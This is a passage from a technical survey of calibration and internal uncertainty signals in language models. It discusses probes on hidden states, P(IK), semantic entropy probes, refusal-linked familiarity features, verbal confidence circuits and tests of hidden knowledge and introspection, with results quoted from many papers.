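Theorem 7 also concerns loss and calibration on the same distribution of questions, but developers do not pre-train models only on GSM8K or TriviaQA. Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that pre-training data is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on each of these sets. They add that a model is calibrated on several sets at once exactly when no adjustment based on both its confidence and the set would lower its loss. To learn such adjustments, the model must recognize which set a question comes from. Mathematics and trivia questions are easy to recognize, but a test in an unusual format might resemble nothing in the training data.

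The same condition shows when good average calibration can hide local errors. The earlier model gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 but was right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions. An adjustment based on confidence alone would not reduce the loss, because the average is already correct. Separate adjustments for the two subjects would reduce it by 0.116 nats per history question and 0.087 per chemistry question. Since subjects are easy to recognize, training should produce these adjustments if the argument is right.

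The theory does not predict calibration on groups of questions that are hard to recognize, such as ordinary-looking questions that most sources answer wrongly. It also gives less reason to expect calibration on rare types of question. If a type accounts for one in a million training examples, reducing the loss on each by 0.1 nats lowers the average loss by only 0.0000001 nats. Poor calibration on particular tasks, such as the BIG-Bench ones in Kadavath and colleagues' appendix, is therefore compatible with the theory.

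### Miscalibration that training leaves in place

Some large calibration errors survive pre-training. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's average uncertainty per token when generating text to its average loss per token on human text. The two would be equal if the model matched human text. They had base models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' uncertainty rose steadily as they wrote, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

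Increasing model size reduced this error only slightly on prose. Based on the paper's approximate scaling exponents, a tenfold increase in size would reduce it by about 11% on the two prose datasets and about 50% on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes picks a rare token, which becomes part of its context and leads it further from anything in its training text.

Lowering the temperature reduces the uncertainty but raises the loss on human text, so it is not an improvement that pre-training has missed. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction exists that doesn't raise the loss, provided that another model can learn to predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each possible next token. They consider their procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position. They do not think this prediction task is especially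 complex, but they leave open how accurately a large network could do it. If networks could learn it easily, the remaining error would be evidence against the premise that pre-training makes every easy improvement. Either way, good calibration on short answers is no reason to expect good calibration over a long passage.

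## Signals of uncertainty inside the network

An internal uncertainty signal is a quantity in a model's hidden states that varies with how likely the model is to be right, or with how much its answers would differ between runs. Such a signal could help detect errors that aren't apparent from the written answer.

Researchers make three claims about uncertainty signals inside the network, and each needs its own evidence. A signal is decodable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. The network uses a signal if changing it changes the model's behaviour, such as whether it declines to answer. The model can report a signal if the model's stated confidence depends on it.

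If a model makes more mistakes on long questions, a probe could predict its errors from question length, which the hidden states probably reflect, even if no part of the network uses length to estimate uncertainty. To show that the network uses a signal, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see how the model's behavior changes.

### How to train a probe

Training a probe requires choosing labels, a layer, a token position and a set of test questions. The labels usually mark answers as right or wrong, which requires an answer key, but a probe can also learn to predict something else, such as how much the model's answers vary. The best layer is often in the middle of the network or somewhat later, because the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token.

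The token position matters because a hidden state can reflect only the text up to its own token. A probe at the end of the question can estimate whether the model is likely to answer correctly, while a probe at the end of the answer can also use what the model wrote.

A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries has enough parameters to fit random labels on 1,000 questions perfectly, so its accuracy is informative only on questions left out of training. Even a probe that does well on those questions may have learned a shortcut, such as that the chemistry questions in this dataset are hard. Testing it on topics or datasets outside its training data is stricter.

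### P(IK) on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) with a value head, an extra output that turns the hidden state at the end of the question into a single number. The head was trained to predict the share of 30 sampled answers that were right. They also retrained the whole model, so P(IK) may use information that the original hidden states did not contain.

After training on TriviaQA alone, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table compares this version with one trained on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for a missing word in a passage. Neither version was trained on the GSM8K word problems. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's 30 answers to it were right.

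| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Trivia-only training transferred worst to LAMBADA. P(IK) was low on all kinds of LAMBADA questions, including those the model could answer, and the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. The ranking was also poor, with an AUROC of 0.606, so rescaling the scores would not have helped much. On arithmetic, the ranking transferred well and the main problem was the scale.

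Broader training improved P(IK)'s ranking of GSM8K questions but did not fix its calibration. The scores were mostly too low after training on trivia alone and too high after training on four tasks. P(IK) thus transfers to new tasks better as a ranking than as a probability, and even the ranking is unreliable on some tasks. Transfer was better in larger models.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) changes with the text around a question. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had included no such articles. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short ones raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

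For GSM8K problems, the researchers added hints taken from worked solutions. P(IK) generally rose as the hints revealed more of the solution. Hints with faulty reasoning, which came from the model's own failed attempts, produced lower scores than good hints but still made the classifier's scores somewhat too high. Hints written for a different problem lowered the score.

A classifier that had only learned which topics are easy could not produce these changes, because the question stays the same. P(IK) also does not rise with just any added text, since the irrelevant hints lowered it. P(IK) may still track how hard a question is for models in general. A comparison of two models with different pre-training data found that only a small part of the score was specific to each model.

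### Probes for true and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe without changing the language model. They argue that a model needs to represent whether a statement is true in order to predict what follows. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to then call this an old misconception.

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by inserting a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

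At the best layer, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. With Llama, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with representations from BERT, so it could learn little from the wording of the statements alone. OPT also got about 54% when the prompt showed it several labelled statements and asked it to judge the next one, so its hidden states contained information that its answers did not reflect.

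The probe did less well on sentences that OPT had written. Three people checked 245 of them, and about half were true. The best AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy was 64% at the usual cutoff of 0.5 because the probe classified too many sentences as true. A cutoff fitted to some of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

A model commits to one token at a time, so it can write a sentence that its own hidden states later indicate is false. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of "Pluto is the smallest", an opening that leaves few true continuations. GPT-4 incorrectly completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system". The information that would reveal such an error may arise only after the model has written the words.

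### Probes that need no answer key

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to find truth in hidden states without labels, which people may be unable to supply for hard questions. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". A linear probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training lowers the average of

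$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both is consistent but has a loss of 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

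Across five models and ten datasets, probes trained without labels averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and linear probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Training without labels doesn't determine which of a probe's two outputs means "true", so the researchers used whichever assignment scored better.

They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were not misled, so the evidence that a probe can stay accurate when the model's output becomes less accurate comes mainly from this one model.

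The method's loss does not refer to truth, so any property that holds for exactly one of the two statements would satisfy it, such as agreement with an opinion in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most prominent of these properties may not be knowledge. The loss also rewards values near 0 and 1 however unsure the model is, so these values are not suitable as calibrated confidence.

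Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict how varied a model's answers are, which requires no answer key. For each question they drew ten answers at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe predicted this label from a single hidden state. Its AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95 when the hidden state was taken at the end of a short answer, and only slightly lower when it was taken at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

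The result from before the model answers suggests that the hidden states already contain at least a rough prediction of the model's own answers. This is relevant to the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, whose adapters needed extra training to make that prediction.

Some of the highest scores have a trivial explanation. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, includes many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can't vary much in meaning, so a probe can do well just by recognizing the format. The results of another experiment are harder to explain this way. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had not been trained with such passages.

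Entropy probes and probes trained on correctness detected errors about equally well on familiar question sets. On unfamiliar sets, the entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either probe. Since an entropy probe approximates sampling, it will also tend to miss errors that the model repeats every time.

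### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got nearly the same accuracies. They then built a harder set of statements by keeping only facts that the model appeared to know and replacing the absurd falsehoods with ones that it assigned a fairly high probability. With Llama 2 7B, the original probes were 74% accurate on these statements at the best layer, and probes trained on the new kind of statement were 77% accurate.

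Their last test used the models' own answers to TriviaQA. They drew ten answers to each question, had GPT-4o mini grade them, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged 56% to 59% accuracy, depending on the model and layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This choice of questions makes the test unusually hard. If a model gets every question right half the time, even a perfect P(IK) would give them all the same score, so a probe can succeed only by distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. The result is compatible with the evidence that hidden states reflect which questions a model can answer, but it counts against the stronger claim that they carry a general marker of falsehood, at least in OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B.

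### Familiar names and refusals

The probes described so far show only that information can be decoded. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model uses one internal signal, the familiarity of a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

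One study analysed the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, networks that express each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". A known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

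The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, but the researchers tested them in the chat model, which Google had also trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. They asked the 2-billion-parameter version 100 questions about unknown names and changed the features in three ways:

- Adding the unknown-name feature to the hidden states raised the refusal rate to nearly 100%. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player.
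- Adding the known-name feature lowered the refusal rate slightly. In one example, the model then invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.
- Changing the weights so that no layer could write the unknown-name feature greatly reduced refusals.

Removing the feature by changing the weights gives the best evidence that the chat model uses it, because it shows that the model's ordinary refusals depended on the feature. Adding the features is weaker evidence, because the researchers added them at about twice the size of the hidden state, and so large an addition could cause behaviour that never occurs in normal use. The feature already existed in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected it to a new behaviour. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

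Such features might cause a refusal when a name is unfamiliar, or the model might refuse by default unless a familiar name switches the refusal off. Removing the unknown-name feature had a large effect and adding the known-name feature had a small one, which fits the first mechanism better, although a model could use both.

A model's familiarity with a subject only partly predicts whether its answer will be right. For example, it may recognize a player's name and still get the player's birth date wrong.

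### A confidence signal just after the answer

A signal that appears after the answer can depend on what the model wrote. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model for the answer to a trivia question and then for its confidence. The hidden state at the line break after the answer can't reflect the request for confidence, because the request comes later in the text.

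The researchers found the direction in the hidden states that separates high stated confidence from low. Shifting the line break's hidden state along this direction raised or lowered the stated confidence, but the same shift one token later had no effect. They then copied the line break's hidden state from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The second question's stated confidence fell, although its text and answer had not changed. This is strong evidence that the line break carries information about confidence and not just a copy of the answer.

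In another experiment, they blocked the last token before the rating from using certain earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break changed about 21%. Stated confidence thus depends partly on a signal the network computes before the request for a rating. The signal is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line break's hidden state explained 38%.

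Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the same signal helps a model find its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

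A linear probe at the line break predicted the model's verdicts on its own answers with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of stated confidence, token probability and actual correctness. On wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 in one of the paper's analyses and 0.892 in another, compared with 0.715 for the other measures. These figures measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is right. The model approves 68% of its wrong answers, so even a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would miss those errors.

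The line break also held some information about which errors the model could correct. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, which is too weak to be of much practical use, though the other measures did no better than chance. The result was stronger for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.774 against 0.568.

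The researchers tested whether the network uses the signal by measuring error detection with $d'$, which is 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In some runs they corrupted the answer in the prompt and then restored the original hidden state at a single position. In others they left the answer intact and replaced hidden states with average ones.

| Change to the network | $d'$ |
|---|---|
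| None | 1.17 |
| Answer corrupted | 0.09 |
| Answer corrupted, line break restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Answer corrupted, next token restored | No recovery |
| Line break averaged | Within 0.07 of 1.17 |
| Last answer token averaged at layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Last answer token and line break averaged at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the hidden state at the line break recovered 74% of the lost ability, so that state is enough to support most of the model's error detection. But the model doesn't need it when the rest of the network is intact, since averaging it alone made almost no difference. Averaging both the line break and the answer token did more damage than averaging the answer token alone, which suggests that the two carry overlapping information. A probe could also predict the verdicts from the token after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect, so the experiment found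 no sign that the network uses the information there.

Both models in the error-detection experiments were instruct models, so the results don't show whether a base model evaluates its answers in this way.

### How much of the signal a model reports

The experiments show that Gemma's stated confidence reflects part of its internal signal, since changing the signal changes the stated number, but it leaves much of the signal out. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the probe's output and the model's stated confidence, and the probe was much better at predicting which errors the model would later flag.

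Hidden states can contain a usable signal of whether an answer is right even when the model's stated confidence carries almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites experiments by Cacioli in which linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence on the same questions was near chance.

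## What internal signals add to the output and to the question itself

A high AUROC alone doesn't show that a model has hidden knowledge or self-knowledge, though researchers have inferred both from probes that separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. Hidden knowledge is information in the model that its output doesn't reveal, so a probe has to predict correctness better than an observer could from the output, including its token probabilities. Self-knowledge is information about where the model's own knowledge ends, so the probe has to do better than an observer who judges only how hard the question is, without looking inside the model.

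### The case for hidden knowledge

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025) probed the tokens of the answer itself and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one, according to Villuri, Shaik and Doboli in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a similar gap for numbers. A linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

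Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a testable definition. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and compute

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This is nearly the AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states reaches a higher $K$ than any score based on its output.

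One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58 bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
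| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would give the wrong answer "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. The probe's scores are still poorly calibrated, since it gives the correct answer "Volvo" only 0.080.

The full experiment used 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if it had not come up, and had another model grade them all. No person or thing in the training questions appeared in the test questions, so the probe could not rely on memorized facts about them.

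The probe had the highest $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B it was 12.5%.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. On about one in six of these questions (9% of the full set), the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. This is probably better than chance, because random ranking would match it only if the model typically gave about five different wrong answers per question, and 1,000 samples on an obscure fact probably contain more.

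The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer and 21.2% for greedy decoding. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but a real system would not have those answers.

### How much the output already contains

Villuri and colleagues gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sets of logical premises and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50% and its answers gave no information about validity. But a linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with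 an AUROC of 0.96.

The margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, and the model answers YES whenever it is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, but they tended to be higher for valid conclusions, and the margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The output therefore already contained most of the internal signal about validity, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. Moving it from 0 to about 2.9, a value fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, about three-quarters of the way to the probe's 90%.

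| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the larger models, the probe adds only about 0.01 to the margin's AUROC. The 8B model's written answers are less accurate than the 4B model's, mostly because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. The smallest model's bias toward YES also appears in its base version, so post-training did not create it.

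Altered conclusions often sound implausible by themselves, so part of the probe's signal did not come from logic. A probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises from the input. But when the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, AUROC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the network also computes something from the premises.

The output captures less when a model has only partly worked out an answer. Villuri and colleagues also asked the 0.6B model where an ant would end up after several moves on a grid. For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. For longer paths, both were close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.58.

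Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Moving a cutoff does not change which of two answers scores higher, so a misplaced cutoff can't explain their results. A better objection is that they fitted the probe to graded answers but left the output scores unfitted. A fairer comparison would fit a combination of several output signals to the same graded answers.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a baseline without hidden states to predict errors on two sets of cybersecurity questions. It combined the text and format of the answer, token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and the text of the prompt. In the recall task, a model had to name the catalogue code of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent code. The other task was multiple choice. The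 table shows how well each source of information predicted errors, and how much adding hidden states to the rest raised AUROC.

| Instruct model | Task | AUROC, output and prompt | AUROC, hidden states alone | Gain from adding hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.028 |
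| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.039 |

On the recall task, the hidden states added almost nothing despite an AUROC of 0.944, because the code that the model wrote was enough to predict nearly all the errors. On the multiple-choice task, the gains are small but clearly larger than chance variation, and they depend on the baseline. When Li and colleagues gave the baseline only the text of the chosen option, without the rest of Llama's response, the gain rose from 0.039 to 0.060. Their multiple-choice baseline also lacked P(True), the best output score in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, so even 0.039 may be too high.

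Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much the probes overlap with output confidence when predicting a model's loss at each token of Wikipedia articles. Across 14 models, controlling for the highest token probability and the size of the hidden state removed an average of 60% of the rank correlation between the probes' scores and the loss (range 44% to 76%). The remaining correlation was 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 3B but only 0.09 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a probe that is useful on one model may be redundant on another of the same size. High loss means that the next token was unexpected, which is different from a wrong answer, so the 60% figure can't be assumed to apply to factual questions.

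The claim that models know more than they say is therefore true of their written answers, because these can leave out nearly everything the network has computed. The claim is much weaker for someone who has the token probabilities and some graded examples. In the tests with fitted baselines, hidden states improve on those baselines by between almost nothing and a few hundredths of AUROC. They seem to add more when a small model is halfway to an answer. They may also add more when ranking answers to obscure questions, although the 40% gap might shrink against a fitted combination of output scores.

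### Recognizing hard questions

An internal signal that predicts correctness better than the output does could still carry information only about the question, not about the model. Anyone can guess that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the birthday of a minor novelist. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 62%, 33% and 20% on three categories of question. If the categories were equally common, a score based only on the category would have an AUROC of 0.70.

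The study gave the question's category to baselines that otherwise used only the prompt. Hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these baselines across all questions, but 2.5 points less accurately within a category of obscure questions. Both differences are smaller than the variation between parts of the test data. Like Kossen and colleagues, the study notes that correctness depends partly on facts outside the model. A refusal, by contrast, is the model's own decision, so some internal state must determine it.

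Kadavath and colleagues had already tested whether P(IK) measures more than difficulty. They compared two models with different pre-training data on questions that only one of the two could answer. P(IK) was higher on average for the models that knew the answers (0.463 and 0.477) than for those that did not (0.408 and 0.409). If it reflected only how hard a question is for models in general, the averages would have been about the same.

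P(IK) depends on the particular model, but only by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test may understate the effect, since questions that only one of two similar models can answer are probably borderline for both. But a difference of 0.06 does not require self-knowledge. The researchers trained each P(IK) on its own model's graded answers, and an outside observer could also learn from those grades that, for example, one model is better at sport and the other at geography.

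The right comparison is therefore with an observer who sees the question and the model's past results but not its hidden states. The observer's computing power must also be limited, because an observer with unlimited computing power could run a copy of the model. A network computes its hidden states from the question using fixed weights, so strictly speaking they can't contain information that the question lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by requiring the model's self-report to be more reliable than anything a third party could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. A model that passes such a test has privileged access to its own states.

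Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) give an example in *Confidence Without Cause* in which hidden states clearly outperform the wording of the question. They wrote physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They then changed that detail and checked whether the model's probability for the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. It did for 70 of 140 problems with Qwen2.5 7B and for 32 with Llama 3.1 8B. Only 25 problems showed this drop in both models, so the weakness depends partly on the model.

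A probe on Qwen's hidden states predicted which problems would have this effect with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier given only the problem's wording. But a classifier based on the entropy of Qwen's next-token probabilities reached 0.727, which was within statistical error of the probe. The hidden states thus contained information about the model that was not in the wording, but most of it was also available from the output.

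### What trained confidence tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Like Kadavath and colleagues, they retrained the network along with an added readout and took the prediction before the model answered.

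They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. In these invented cases, option A is right.

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
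|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the readout's correlation with accuracy was 0.73 on test topics absent from training.

Trained confidence followed accuracy more closely on familiar questions and output consistency more closely on unfamiliar ones. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on new specialties, its confidence correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test problems resembled the training problems, whereas the medical test covered separate fields such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science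 and medicine, confidence followed consistency there too. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency.

Yax and colleagues call the tracking of accuracy a third-person form of self-assessment, because the model learns from its past results much as an outside observer would. They call the tracking of consistency a first-person form, because it reads a property of the model's own state. Only the first-person form carried over to new subjects. It also remained when they moved the readout to the middle of the network, so it does not merely copy the finished output.

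The part of trained confidence that looks most like self-knowledge is a forecast of how concentrated the model's answers will be. Anyone with access to the option probabilities can calculate that concentration directly. The hidden state makes the forecast available before the model answers, but after the model answers, the hidden state adds little to what the output already provides. Some of the forecast may be possible from the question alone, since obscure questions tend to get scattered answers from any model.

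### The model that is always wrong in the same way

The last row of the table above is the hardest case for every measure based on agreement. If all 100 samples from a model give a goldfish's memory as three seconds, semantic confidence and semantic entropy miss the error, and so will a trained confidence score that follows output consistency.

Calibration can still be good. If the model is right on 90% of the questions it answers this uniformly, a score of 0.9 for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but the goldfish answer gets the same score as the rest. In Yax and colleagues' medical test, Qwen's trained confidence never fell below 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

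Yax and colleagues suggest that a network may hold a false belief exactly as it holds a true one, in which case no reading of its internal state could expose the error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues found a class of errors that fits this description in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026). The hidden states for these errors largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods fail on them. Another class of errors has distinctive hidden states and can be detected reliably. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true.

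A network sometimes holds information that points away from an answer it gives confidently. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 in the Volvo example, yet the probe ranked it below both correct answers. When Qwen3 4B misjudged 82 of Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, a probe trained on other problems gave the right verdict on 63% of them. If the network holds only the misconception, evidence of the error has to come from outside it, for example from graded answers to similar questions. Yax and colleagues found this kind of accuracy tracking only near the training data.

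### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation, since both answers share it. Servedio and colleagues ran a close variant of this test on OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and their probes did only slightly better than chance.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a stronger result with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model wrote out its reasoning on logic puzzles, and a probe read the hidden states from the first 48 tokens, excluding responses that had already stated an answer. In predicting whether the final answer would be correct, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

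Question difficulty could explain some of this, though Kirin's data do not show how much. On 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.05, within statistical error. But when Kirin paired a right and a wrong response to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. With only 73 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K, where the model is right about 95% of the time, leaving few wrong responses to pair.

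The visible text can produce that 74%, though differences in question difficulty can't. A separate language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was already in the text. A comparison within one question therefore needs an outside observer who reads the response as well as the question.

Gekhman and colleagues' experiment also compares answers within a question. It gives good evidence of hidden knowledge, but that knowledge is about the world. To rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", the probe needs information about buses and engines, not about Gemma. A different model with more information about vehicles could rank them the same way.

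### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence that models can observe their own states. In one, researchers label sentences according to the model's hidden states, put some labelled examples in the prompt, and ask the model to label a new sentence. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the model, so the model could have succeeded by recognizing what sentences with the same label had in common. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, the models' performance fell closer to chance.

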